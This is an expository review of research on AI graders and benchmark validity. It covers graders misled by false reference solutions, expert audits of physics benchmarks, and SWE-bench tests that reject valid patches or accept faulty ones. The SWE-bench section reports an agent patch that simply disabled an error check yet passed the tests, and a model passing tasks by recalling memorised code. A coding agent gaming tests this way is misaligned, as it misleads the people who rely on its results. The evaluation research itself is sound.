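In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reference solution is wrong. At Durham University, they collected 1,151 physics questions: 350 from GCSE papers, 370 from A-level papers (usually taken at 18) and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth 1 or 2 marks. GPT-3.5, a much older language model, had answered each question for an earlier study. Real students make different mistakes and may use other methods, so the results do not directly show how the graders would perform in a classroom.

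Three human markers scored every answer using the question and the correct reference answer, without the official marking scheme. All three agreed on 76.7% of the answers, and two of the three agreed on another 20.5%. The majority mark became the standard for these answers, and the rounded average became the standard for the remaining 32.

Five AI graders then marked the same answers under three conditions:

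- **Blind:** the grader had only the question, the answer and the number of marks available.
- **Correct solution:** the grader also had the official solution.
- **False solution:** the grader had a version that DeepSeek-V3.2 had deliberately corrupted, for example by changing a sign, doubling the main number or making it wrong by a factor of ten.

The last two conditions used the same prompt, with instructions for the grader to compare the answer with the solution, be strict, and credit an alternative method that was clearly correct.

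The table shows errors as shares of the marks available. Rank agreement is calculated across all 1,151 answers together, and again 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Grader | Error, blind | Error, correct solution | Error, false solution | Rank agreement, blind | Rank agreement, correct solution | Rank agreement, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
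| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Mean mark of all five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

Every grader was more accurate with a correct solution than with none, and much less accurate with a false one. The human markers' average error was 0.051, although each of them had helped to set the standard. A grader that gave every answer zero would have had an error of about 0.62, because the answers earned 61.6% of the marks on average. The graders therefore deferred to the false solutions often, but not always.

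The false solutions harmed the grading of correct answers. With them, the graders withheld on average between 29% and 60% of the marks for the 652 answers that earned full marks under the human standard, compared with roughly 4% to 12% in the other two conditions. In five cases involving questions worth several marks, all five graders gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks, even though its working was clear.

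The ranking of answers stayed largely the same. Correct answers still score higher on average because some of them keep their marks, while wrong answers usually don't match a false solution either and still get low marks. But the set contained only one answer to each question, so the ranking compares answers to different questions. If two students answer the same question, one correctly and one incorrectly, a grader that follows a false solution may give both zero.

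In another part of the study, reference material had the opposite effect on accuracy and ranking. The graders marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. When they saw five example scripts with their human marks, the error of their mean mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, but rank agreement was close to zero with or without the examples. The graders had apparently learned what marks were typical without getting better at recognising a good essay. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, so there was little reliable ranking to reproduce.

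Even a correct reference solution did not help every valid answer. When the graders were given one, the number of physics answers that got full marks from all five graders and zero from the humans fell from 13 to 2, but the number that got zero from all the graders and full marks from the humans rose from 9 to 12. An increase of three could be chance, but the solution clearly did not stop the graders from rejecting valid answers. Yeadon and colleagues found that the graders had trouble with estimates, rounding and unexpected wording. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre field is than a 100-yard one. The textbook's answer was 9.4 yards, and all the graders rejected 9.361.

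### Graders that ignore the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that AI graders often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. For each question, they also generated two one-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Thirteen graders judged both answers against both references. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the dataset. For example, when the question asked who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

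A verdict counted as accurate if it followed the supplied reference, so with the swapped reference, the grader was supposed to accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan. Random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points on NQ-Open, a set of general knowledge questions, and by 48.7 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-5 lost only 2.8 and 2.3 points. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

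Several results point to the models' own knowledge as the cause. When the swapped reference was the grader's own answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was greater when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations for cases where asking it to reason had turned an accurate verdict into an inaccurate one. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference based on outside knowledge. In the Mowgli example, the model wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected Bing Russell.

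The table shows how often four of the graders gave credit on SciQ when the reference was false. The "matching" answer is the wrong one that agrees with the false reference.

| Grader | True answer, random swap | Matching answer, random swap | True answer, plausible swap | Matching answer, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |
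| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 almost always followed the false reference. Llama and Qwen often credited the true answer despite it, though Qwen was also lenient in general, accepting 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers even with the original reference. GPT-4o usually rejected both answers after a random swap. It behaved as if an answer had to be true and match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false.

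### Why the two results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the two studies defining a mistake differently. The Durham study compared the graders with human markers who had the correct answer, while Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared them with whatever reference they had supplied. If the reference names Bing Russell, a grader that rejects Shere Khan is wrong by the first standard but correct by the second.

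The studies also mostly tested different cases. Many of the failures in the swapped-reference experiment involved a wrong answer that matched the wrong reference. Such matches would have been rare at Durham, where GPT-3.5 wrote its answers before the false solutions existed. Both studies also tested correct answers against a false reference, and those results broadly agree. After random swaps on NQ-Open, all 13 graders rejected most of the correct answers, at rates from 65% to 99%. On SciQ, nine of the 13 rejected most of them. A grader's own knowledge often led it to reject a wrong answer that matched the false reference, but not to accept the correct answer.

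The remaining differences may depend partly on the task. A model can recall who Mowgli's enemy is, but it usually has to calculate the force on the floor of a swimming pool. The main Durham prompts asked for a mark without written reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step first, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. But its blind error also fell, from 0.185 to 0.108, so the extra error caused by the false solution shrank only from 0.184 to 0.145.

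A grader's knowledge does not fully explain how much it trusts the reference. Grok 4.1 was almost as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro when marking blind, but its error with false solutions was 0.384, against 0.216 for Gemini. GPT-5 followed the swapped references even though it had identified them as incorrect when asked separately. Models trained to reason before answering may stick more closely to the reference. DeepSeek-Reasoner, one such model, had a blind error of only 0.103 but an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2. Similarly, random swaps affected the reasoning versions of two Qwen models less than the ordinary versions. This evidence comes from only a few models, which may differ in other ways.

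The form of the reference has a clearer effect. Graders usually followed a plausible false reference more closely than a random one. *No Free Labels* found something similar using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with human graders in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to make it wrong while keeping its style, mainly because the graders rejected correct answers. GPT-4o occasionally detected the error, and in one case it identified that the reference had confused two types of retirement product and accepted the correct answer.

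Durham's false solutions also looked like normal solutions. So do many real mistakes, such as the arithmetic slip in the problem about four stars from Humanity's Last Exam. A nearly correct reference is probably more dangerous than an absurd one, because the grader sees no sign that it is wrong.

Stricter prompts do not fix this. Lee, Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, which cut the accuracy lost to random swaps on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points. But they wanted graders to follow the reference, and when the reference is false, a grader that follows it more closely marks more correct answers wrong.

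### Solving the problem first

A grader that solves the problem before seeing the reference can check the reference against its own solution. The available studies test a simpler method, in which the grader's solution replaces the reference.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models on 21 tasks. With ordinary step-by-step grading, the share of answers the models called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high, depending on the model. Using the grader's own answer as the reference worked better on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, but only for models that could answer more than about half the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

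*No Free Labels* separates the questions the grader could answer from those it could not. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with human graders, again measured by kappa, when it had to choose the more correct of two answers.

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Incorrect | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

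The grader's own answer helped a great deal when it was right and probably did harm when it was wrong, though the evidence of harm comes from fewer questions. The grader can trust its own solution too much, just as it can trust a supplied one too much. This is most likely on hard problems, where a good reference would help most. When a problem has several valid methods, the grader's solution shows only one of them.

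Neither study had a grader solve the problem before seeing a false reference, so neither measures how well doing so protects the grader from being misled by it. The results do suggest that a grader should report a conflict between its own solution and the reference instead of quietly choosing one.

### Grading with and without the reference

Another option is to grade each answer twice, once with the reference and once without it, and review the answers where the two marks differ. The mark given without the reference cannot simply replace the other. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), removing the reference made GPT-5.2 less accurate and much too generous, and graders of olympiad proofs had the same weakness on ProofBench.

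No published study appears to have tested this kind of disagreement as a warning sign. To see how it might work, suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, 600 right and 400 wrong, and the reference is false for 5% of the questions. With the reference, the grader rejects the 30 right answers that conflict with a false reference and judges everything else correctly. Without it, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

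An expert could review only the answers that the grader rejects with the reference and accepts without it. There would be 107 of these, including 27 of the 30 wrongly rejected answers and 80 that really are wrong. Reviewing the opposite disagreements too would add 57 answers and find no further mistakes, because in this example the grader is always right when it accepts an answer with the reference.

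*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) supports this focus on rejections. In its data, grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was much more reliable than a mismatch. The study also tested graders on 26 answers that human annotators judged correct but reference-based labels had marked wrong. Graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.29 to 0.34, while graders given facts retrieved from other sources gave 0.65 to 0.78. Because all 26 answers were correct, this result cannot show whether the facts led graders to accept more wrong answers.

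### Sending disagreements to an expert

The Durham study measured how much error an expert could remove by re-marking only the answers on which the five blind graders disagreed most. The top 20% of answers by disagreement contained 59% of the total error in the graders' mean marks. If the expert marked those correctly, the average error on the remaining answers would be 0.065, compared with 0.127 across all answers before correction. Correcting only the top 5% would remove 19% of the total error.

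This method cannot find mistakes that all the graders share. In blind grading, all five graders gave 22 answers full marks instead of zero, or the reverse, and these answers account for about 15% of the total error. A false solution may make the problem worse because every grader sees the same misleading text, but Yeadon and colleagues did not test the method with false solutions. Repeated runs of one grader rarely disagree. When given false solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 89.5% of answers the same mark in all five runs.

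Disagreement between graders was also much less useful for predicting their error on other tasks. Its correlation with error was 0.85 for the 1,151 questions, but 0.40 for longer university exam questions and −0.28 for essays. Graders may disagree about an essay just because their tastes differ, whereas at least one of them must be wrong if they disagree on a question with one correct result.

A stronger model can't reliably replace the expert. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passed a proof only if all three AI judgements passed it, and the result differed from a human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of these cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the human in 22 and the AI graders in 18. Some disputes were about what the marking standard allowed, such as whether a contestant could cite a classical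 theorem without proving it, and someone has to settle that before any grader can apply the standard.

Human experts can also defer too much. The Durham markers never saw the false solutions, so the study does not show whether people would have resisted them better than the models did. The closest evidence on people comes from a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which involved a machine's verdict rather than a false answer key. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* reports that people who saw the system's assessment before making their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

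An expert can avoid this by marking first. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an examiner graded handwritten university exams before seeing any AI marks, then compared the two sets and changed 19 marks, sometimes adopting the AI grader's mark and sometimes rejecting it. Marking first takes longer than checking the AI grader's work, but the examiner has already formed an opinion when the two marks disagree.

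## How often audits find correct answers marked wrong

Experts can count how often solvers were really wrong by re-marking many rejected answers. Ansari and colleagues, led from Yale University, did this for six physics benchmarks in September 2026. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw mainly on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (on topics from across physics research). Every question is meant to have a definite final answer.

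### Model, grader and benchmark errors

The auditors reviewed answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and gave each failure one of three labels:

- A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer. On one HLE-Physics question, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.
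- A grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejected although the question and the reference answer were sound.
- A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference answer, such as a missing assumption or a mistake in the algebra.

On one PHYBench question, the grader gave GPT-5.6 Sol zero for a correct answer written in a different form from the reference answer. In the question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Each ball has weight *P*, and solvers must find the tension in the rope. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer. The grader scores an answer by its edit distance from the reference, roughly the number of changes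 that would turn one expression into the other.

On four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions where the original grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. The model had one attempt per question on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and up to five on PHYBench and HLE-Physics.

| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
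| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, 148 of the 152 rejections were not due to model errors. With HLE-Physics included, the figure is 238 of 250, or 95%.

This does not mean that the benchmarks reject 95% of correct answers. The share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how good the solver is. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If a solver gets half the questions right, about 5% of its rejected answers are correct. If it gets 95% right, about 49% of them are. The grader rejects the same share of correct answers in both cases, but the stronger solver gives fewer wrong answers to reject.

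The share of correct answers that a grader rejects is a better measure of the grader. The audit allows a rough estimate of this share for the two benchmarks with one attempt per question, assuming that all the accepted answers were correct and their questions sound. The rule-based grader in PRISM-Physics accepted 26 answers and wrongly rejected 48, so it rejected about 65% of the correct answers to sound questions. The UGPhysics grader, which combines rules with a language model, accepted 78 answers and wrongly rejected 3, or about 4%.

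*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) found a similar contrast between graders on four collections of short answers already labelled right or wrong. Math-Verify, a rule-based grader for mathematics, agreed with 65.8% of the labels on average, while GPT-5.4-Mini, a small language model, agreed with 91.0%.

### Which rejected answers were unanticipated solutions

Most grader errors involve unanticipated solutions in the strict sense. The reference answer was right, but the model expressed the same result in a form the grader did not recognise, as in the rope tension example.

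Benchmark errors are more mixed, and some questions allow another defensible reading. A UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring with friction can ever return to its resting position sooner if the friction is below a critical level. The reference answer was no, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes. With less friction the particle can reach the resting position sooner, but it then overshoots. The reference answer holds only if the particle must return without overshooting, which the reviewer thought the authors might have meant but the question did not specify. The model's answer is valid on the literal reading.

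In other cases, the reference is wrong. In one PHYBench problem, the solver must find the slowest possible flow of a medium through which two spacecraft travel, but the reference answer is a long expression that always equals zero. A solver who gives the correct formula would be marked wrong because of this error. Checking the reference would have prevented it, whereas covering more alternative methods would not.

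A few questions have no answer. One in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three choices, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient, whereas the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

A single question can also have several of these faults. In a multiple-choice question from CMT-Benchmark about interacting quantum spins, the reference answer was (a) and (c), while the model chose (a) and (b). The auditors found that the reference answer wrongly omitted (b), that (c) was true only for a slightly different quantity, and that (a) depended on an unstated assumption that the spins form a one-dimensional chain. They rewrote the question so that (a), (b) and (c) are all correct.

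Ansari and colleagues do not report how the 143 benchmark errors divide among these types. Reviewers labelled a case a benchmark error once they found a fault in the question or reference, and they did not have to decide whether the model's answer was right. The audit therefore shows that at least 95 of the 250 rejected answers (38%) were correct. The true number is higher, because some of the answers in the 143 benchmark errors, such as the one about the stars, were also correct.

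In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao and colleagues built a grader that applies rules learned from earlier mistakes and uses a language model for the remaining cases. It agreed with 93% of the labels. They examined 80 of the disagreements, 20 from each of four collections, and judged that their grader was wrong in 27. The other 53 involved labels that were probably wrong, ambiguous reference answers, or questions with more than one valid answer.

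They made these judgements about their own grader. The disagreements could also run in either direction, so the 53 are not all correct answers marked wrong. But the sample suggests that once a grader is fairly accurate, much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as correct. For example, a grader cannot tell whether 1 + 3.14 is an acceptable substitute for 1 + π without considering the problem. It is not acceptable in an exact calculation, but it may be in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

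### What happened to the scores

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty questions and used a language model to grade answers on all six benchmarks. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over several attempts. The last two columns show the average number of questions solved, calculated by multiplying each score by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Solved before | Solved after |
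|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 | 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 | 47.3 |

Scores rose on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics because the new grader accepted many answers that the old graders had rejected. On CMT-Benchmark, the grader stayed the same, and scores rose because experts had repaired 29 of the 50 questions or their references.

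The model's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit because 86 faulty questions no longer counted, although it solved slightly fewer questions than before. Removing them was reasonable, but the way they were selected favours the model. The grader had rejected every attempt at all 86 in the audit run. Reviewers did not look for faulty questions among those the model had passed, where it might have matched a wrong reference answer or happened to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question. If there were 20 such questions and the model solved them every time, removing them too would lower the new score to about 74%.

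The CritPt result is harder to explain. The score of 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and covers 70 questions. CritPt does not publish its reference answers or its verdicts on individual questions, so Ansari and colleagues' experts solved the 56 questions they had the expertise and time for. Before they changed any wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on these 56 against the experts' answers. The missing questions cannot account for the gap, because even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

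Most of the difference must therefore come from how the answers were graded or from the reference answers. The auditors could not tell which because they lacked access to the official materials. They repaired 19 questions and excluded 2, which raised the score to 87.5%. A separate audit by Anthropic corrected 31 of the questions, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The two audits used different models and corrections, but both suggest that the published scores were far too low.

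### How reliable the experts' labels are

Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers and chose the same label for 140 (71%). A third review settled the other 56. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the question or reference, so they agreed that the model was not at fault. In only 22 cases did they disagree about whether the model was at fault, so they agreed on this point 89% of the time. The finding that few rejections were the model's fault is therefore more reliable than the split between grader errors and benchmark errors.

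However, the reviewers may not have been fully independent. On these four benchmarks, they could see an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have made both more likely to choose the same label. The other 54 rejected answers had only one reviewer.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, only one expert reviewed each question, but that expert had to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. The experts found faults in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt questions. These figures are better estimates of how often hard questions are faulty, because the experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them.

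### Software tests that reject correct programs

In software benchmarks, tests serve as the rubric. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. A coding agent, an AI system that can edit and run code, receives a program's code and a description of a problem. It writes a patch, a set of changes intended to solve the problem. The patch must pass every test in two groups that the agent cannot see. One group checks that the patch solves the problem, and the other checks that it has not broken anything else.

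The program's developers usually wrote or edited the tests when they fixed the problem themselves. The tests were meant to check that fix, so the developers had no reason to allow for others that would work. Their fix is the reference solution, and a test based on it can include unnecessary requirements, just as a marking scheme based on one proof can.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to flag it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one flagged task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

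Because one complaint was enough to flag a task, the 61.1% figure probably overstates the problem. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident about the remaining tasks. It kept 500 of them as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

Even this selection contained many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. It distinguishes two main types:

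- Narrow tests, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, demand one particular implementation. In a task about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the agent had to make diagrams show the types of variables. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. An agent could produce correct diagrams and still fail because it had given its function another name.
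- Wide tests, in 18.8%, check behaviour that the description did not request. The developers of sympy, a mathematics program, had fixed three problems with one function at the same time. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Agents often fixed the problem they had been given and then failed on the other two.

A patch that fails a narrow test has usually solved the problem in an unexpected way. One that fails a wide test loses credit because the task description is incomplete, even though the patch may be identical to part of the reference solution.

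The 138 tasks were among the hardest in the benchmark, so the 59.4% fault rate is weak evidence about the rest. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, and there may be more among those that o3 solved consistently.

An agent can also pass a narrow test because its training data included the reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the program. Such tests can favour an agent trained on the expected solution over one that finds its own.

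OpenAI therefore recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation about five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced engineers found faults in 34.1%. These figures also count tasks with misleading descriptions or tests that check too little. Both groups reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the others.

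Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject correct solutions. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve ran ten AI systems three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. At these error rates, an agent that really solved 80% of the tasks would score about 62%.

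For DeepSWE, the two rates were only 1.1% and 0.3%. Its tests are written by hand to check what a program does rather than how, according to the research group Epoch AI. These lower rates fit that design, but Datacurve was evaluating its own product and used an AI judge's opinion as the standard of correctness.

### Loosening the tests

Reviewers can misjudge a test that they only read. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) therefore looked for unfair tests and then checked what happened when they relaxed them. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would accept every correct patch that a competent developer might reasonably write from the task description, without seeing the tests or the original fix. They flagged a task if both models predicted that some of these patches would fail.

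Among tasks that people had already assessed, the two models flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of those without. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Applying the formula that corrects a grader's acceptance rate for its two kinds of error changes the SWE-bench Verified figure by less than one percentage point. But the assessed tasks were mostly clear cases, and the models may make more mistakes on borderline ones.

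One flagged task concerned Django, a tool for building websites. Part of it crashed when a visitor submitted a date with an enormous year. The test required the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0", but the task description did not specify what to return. A patch that returned the submitted values would stop the crash and match how the program already handled other invalid dates, but fail the test.

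Aggarwal and Hu collected patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They selected 2,186 that failed a flagged task's tests for the problem itself but broke nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the task description did not state. The new tests still had to reject the original faulty program and accept the reference solution.

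With these looser tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. Some might have passed only because looser tests are easier to pass, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged.

| Instructions for rewriting the tests | Failed patches that passed, flagged tasks | Failed patches that passed, unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the requirements the two models had identified | 61% | not tested |
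| Remove one requirement, even though the tests are fine | not tested | 29% |
| Decide whether any requirement needs removing | 49% | 0% |

The 29% shows that loosening a fair test can let bad patches through. Most of these patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches and found that in four of the five tasks, they fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had checked. The 0% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that declined to change the unflagged tests was one of the two models that had not flagged them.

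If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are an upper limit on the number of tasks each submission lost to unfair tests, because a rewritten test can also accept wrong patches. In one task about the location of a pylint folder, the rewritten test accepted any full path containing the word "pylint", including clearly wrong ones such as /tmp/pylint.

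### Software tests that accept faulty programs

The same benchmark also accepts patches that do not work. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches that three coding agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

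Wang and colleagues also had a language model write new tests to compare each accepted patch with the reference solution, and these found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. In one task, sympy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates under a particular setting. The agent's patch turned off the check whenever that setting was in use, so sympy no longer raised the error even when the coordinates were imaginary.

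From this sample and the other failures, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong. Behaving differently from the reference solution is poor evidence of a mistake, since most of the sampled patches that did so were not certainly wrong. Differences in the text of the code are even weaker evidence. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 45 of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program.

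*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests and found a higher rate. GPT-5 wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests did not reach. It also created faulty versions of the reference solution that passed the original tests, and wrote tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

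In one example, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. The new test used non-text values, such as numbers, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert the password to text. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the task does not mention non-text passwords, so some reviewers might call this a wide test.

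Making the tests stricter also made some of them too narrow. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results. If they had excluded the 53 tasks instead, the share of rejected patches would have been 15.2%. Without the inspection, they would have reported some valid patches as faulty.

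The stricter tests lowered the scores of 30 leading submissions by 14.6 percentage points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by about 9 points. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give a corrected score, because a patch that passes a looser test might fail a stricter one. Nearly all the agents changed rank in both studies.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of software tests and benchmarks and chose not to combine their error rates because the rates have different denominators. Some are shares of tasks, some of accepted patches, and some of patches that already looked suspicious. The figures above also have different denominators. The 24% is a share of correct patches, the 59.4% is a share of difficult tasks, and the 61% is a share of failed patches on flagged tasks.

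### Applying these rates to long answers

None of these audits covers rubrics for proofs, essays or reports, but their findings are most relevant to how people write such rubrics. A narrow test is like a checkpoint that requires one particular method, and a wide test is like a criterion for something the question did not ask for. Three developers had screened every task in SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and Aggarwal and Hu's models still flagged 23% of the tasks, so similar faults probably remain in long rubrics after an ordinary review.

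The effect on scores is harder to infer. A patch has to pass every test, so one unfair test can make a valid patch fail the whole task, but an answer that fails one unfair rubric criterion usually loses only that criterion's points. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each with an independent 3% chance of being unfair to a given valid answer. About 26% of such rubrics would contain at least one unfair criterion, but the answer would lose only 3% of its points on average.

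In practice, the losses would probably be less evenly spread. A proof by a different method can miss several checkpoints at once, as the solution that tabulated grid paths would if its scheme were read literally. A few valid answers might then lose most of their points even if the average loss across all valid answers was small.

We can infer even less about long answers from the rates for equivalent forms. PRISM-Physics's grader rejected so many correct answers because it relied on fixed rules. The people and language models that grade long answers can usually tell when two expressions are equal, but they have to make other judgements, such as whether an unfamiliar argument is complete and how much credit an unfinished one deserves.

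It is also harder to check whether a long answer was marked correctly. A physicist can rederive a number, and a programmer can run a patch. A proof or an essay is usually checked against another marker's score, and that marker often has the same rubric, as Ma and colleagues' experts did. If the rubric omits a valid approach and both markers follow the rubric, comparing their scores won't show that the lost points were an error.

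## Creative answers and answers beyond the authors' own ability

A valid proof by an unlisted method still does what the marking scheme rewards, which is to prove the result. Essays, designs and research proposals are harder to grade because they can be good for reasons that no criterion mentions. On very hard problems, a solver may also know something that the rubric's authors do not. In either case, graders who follow the rubric faithfully can give the best answers too little credit.

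### Qualities that graders notice only in the work

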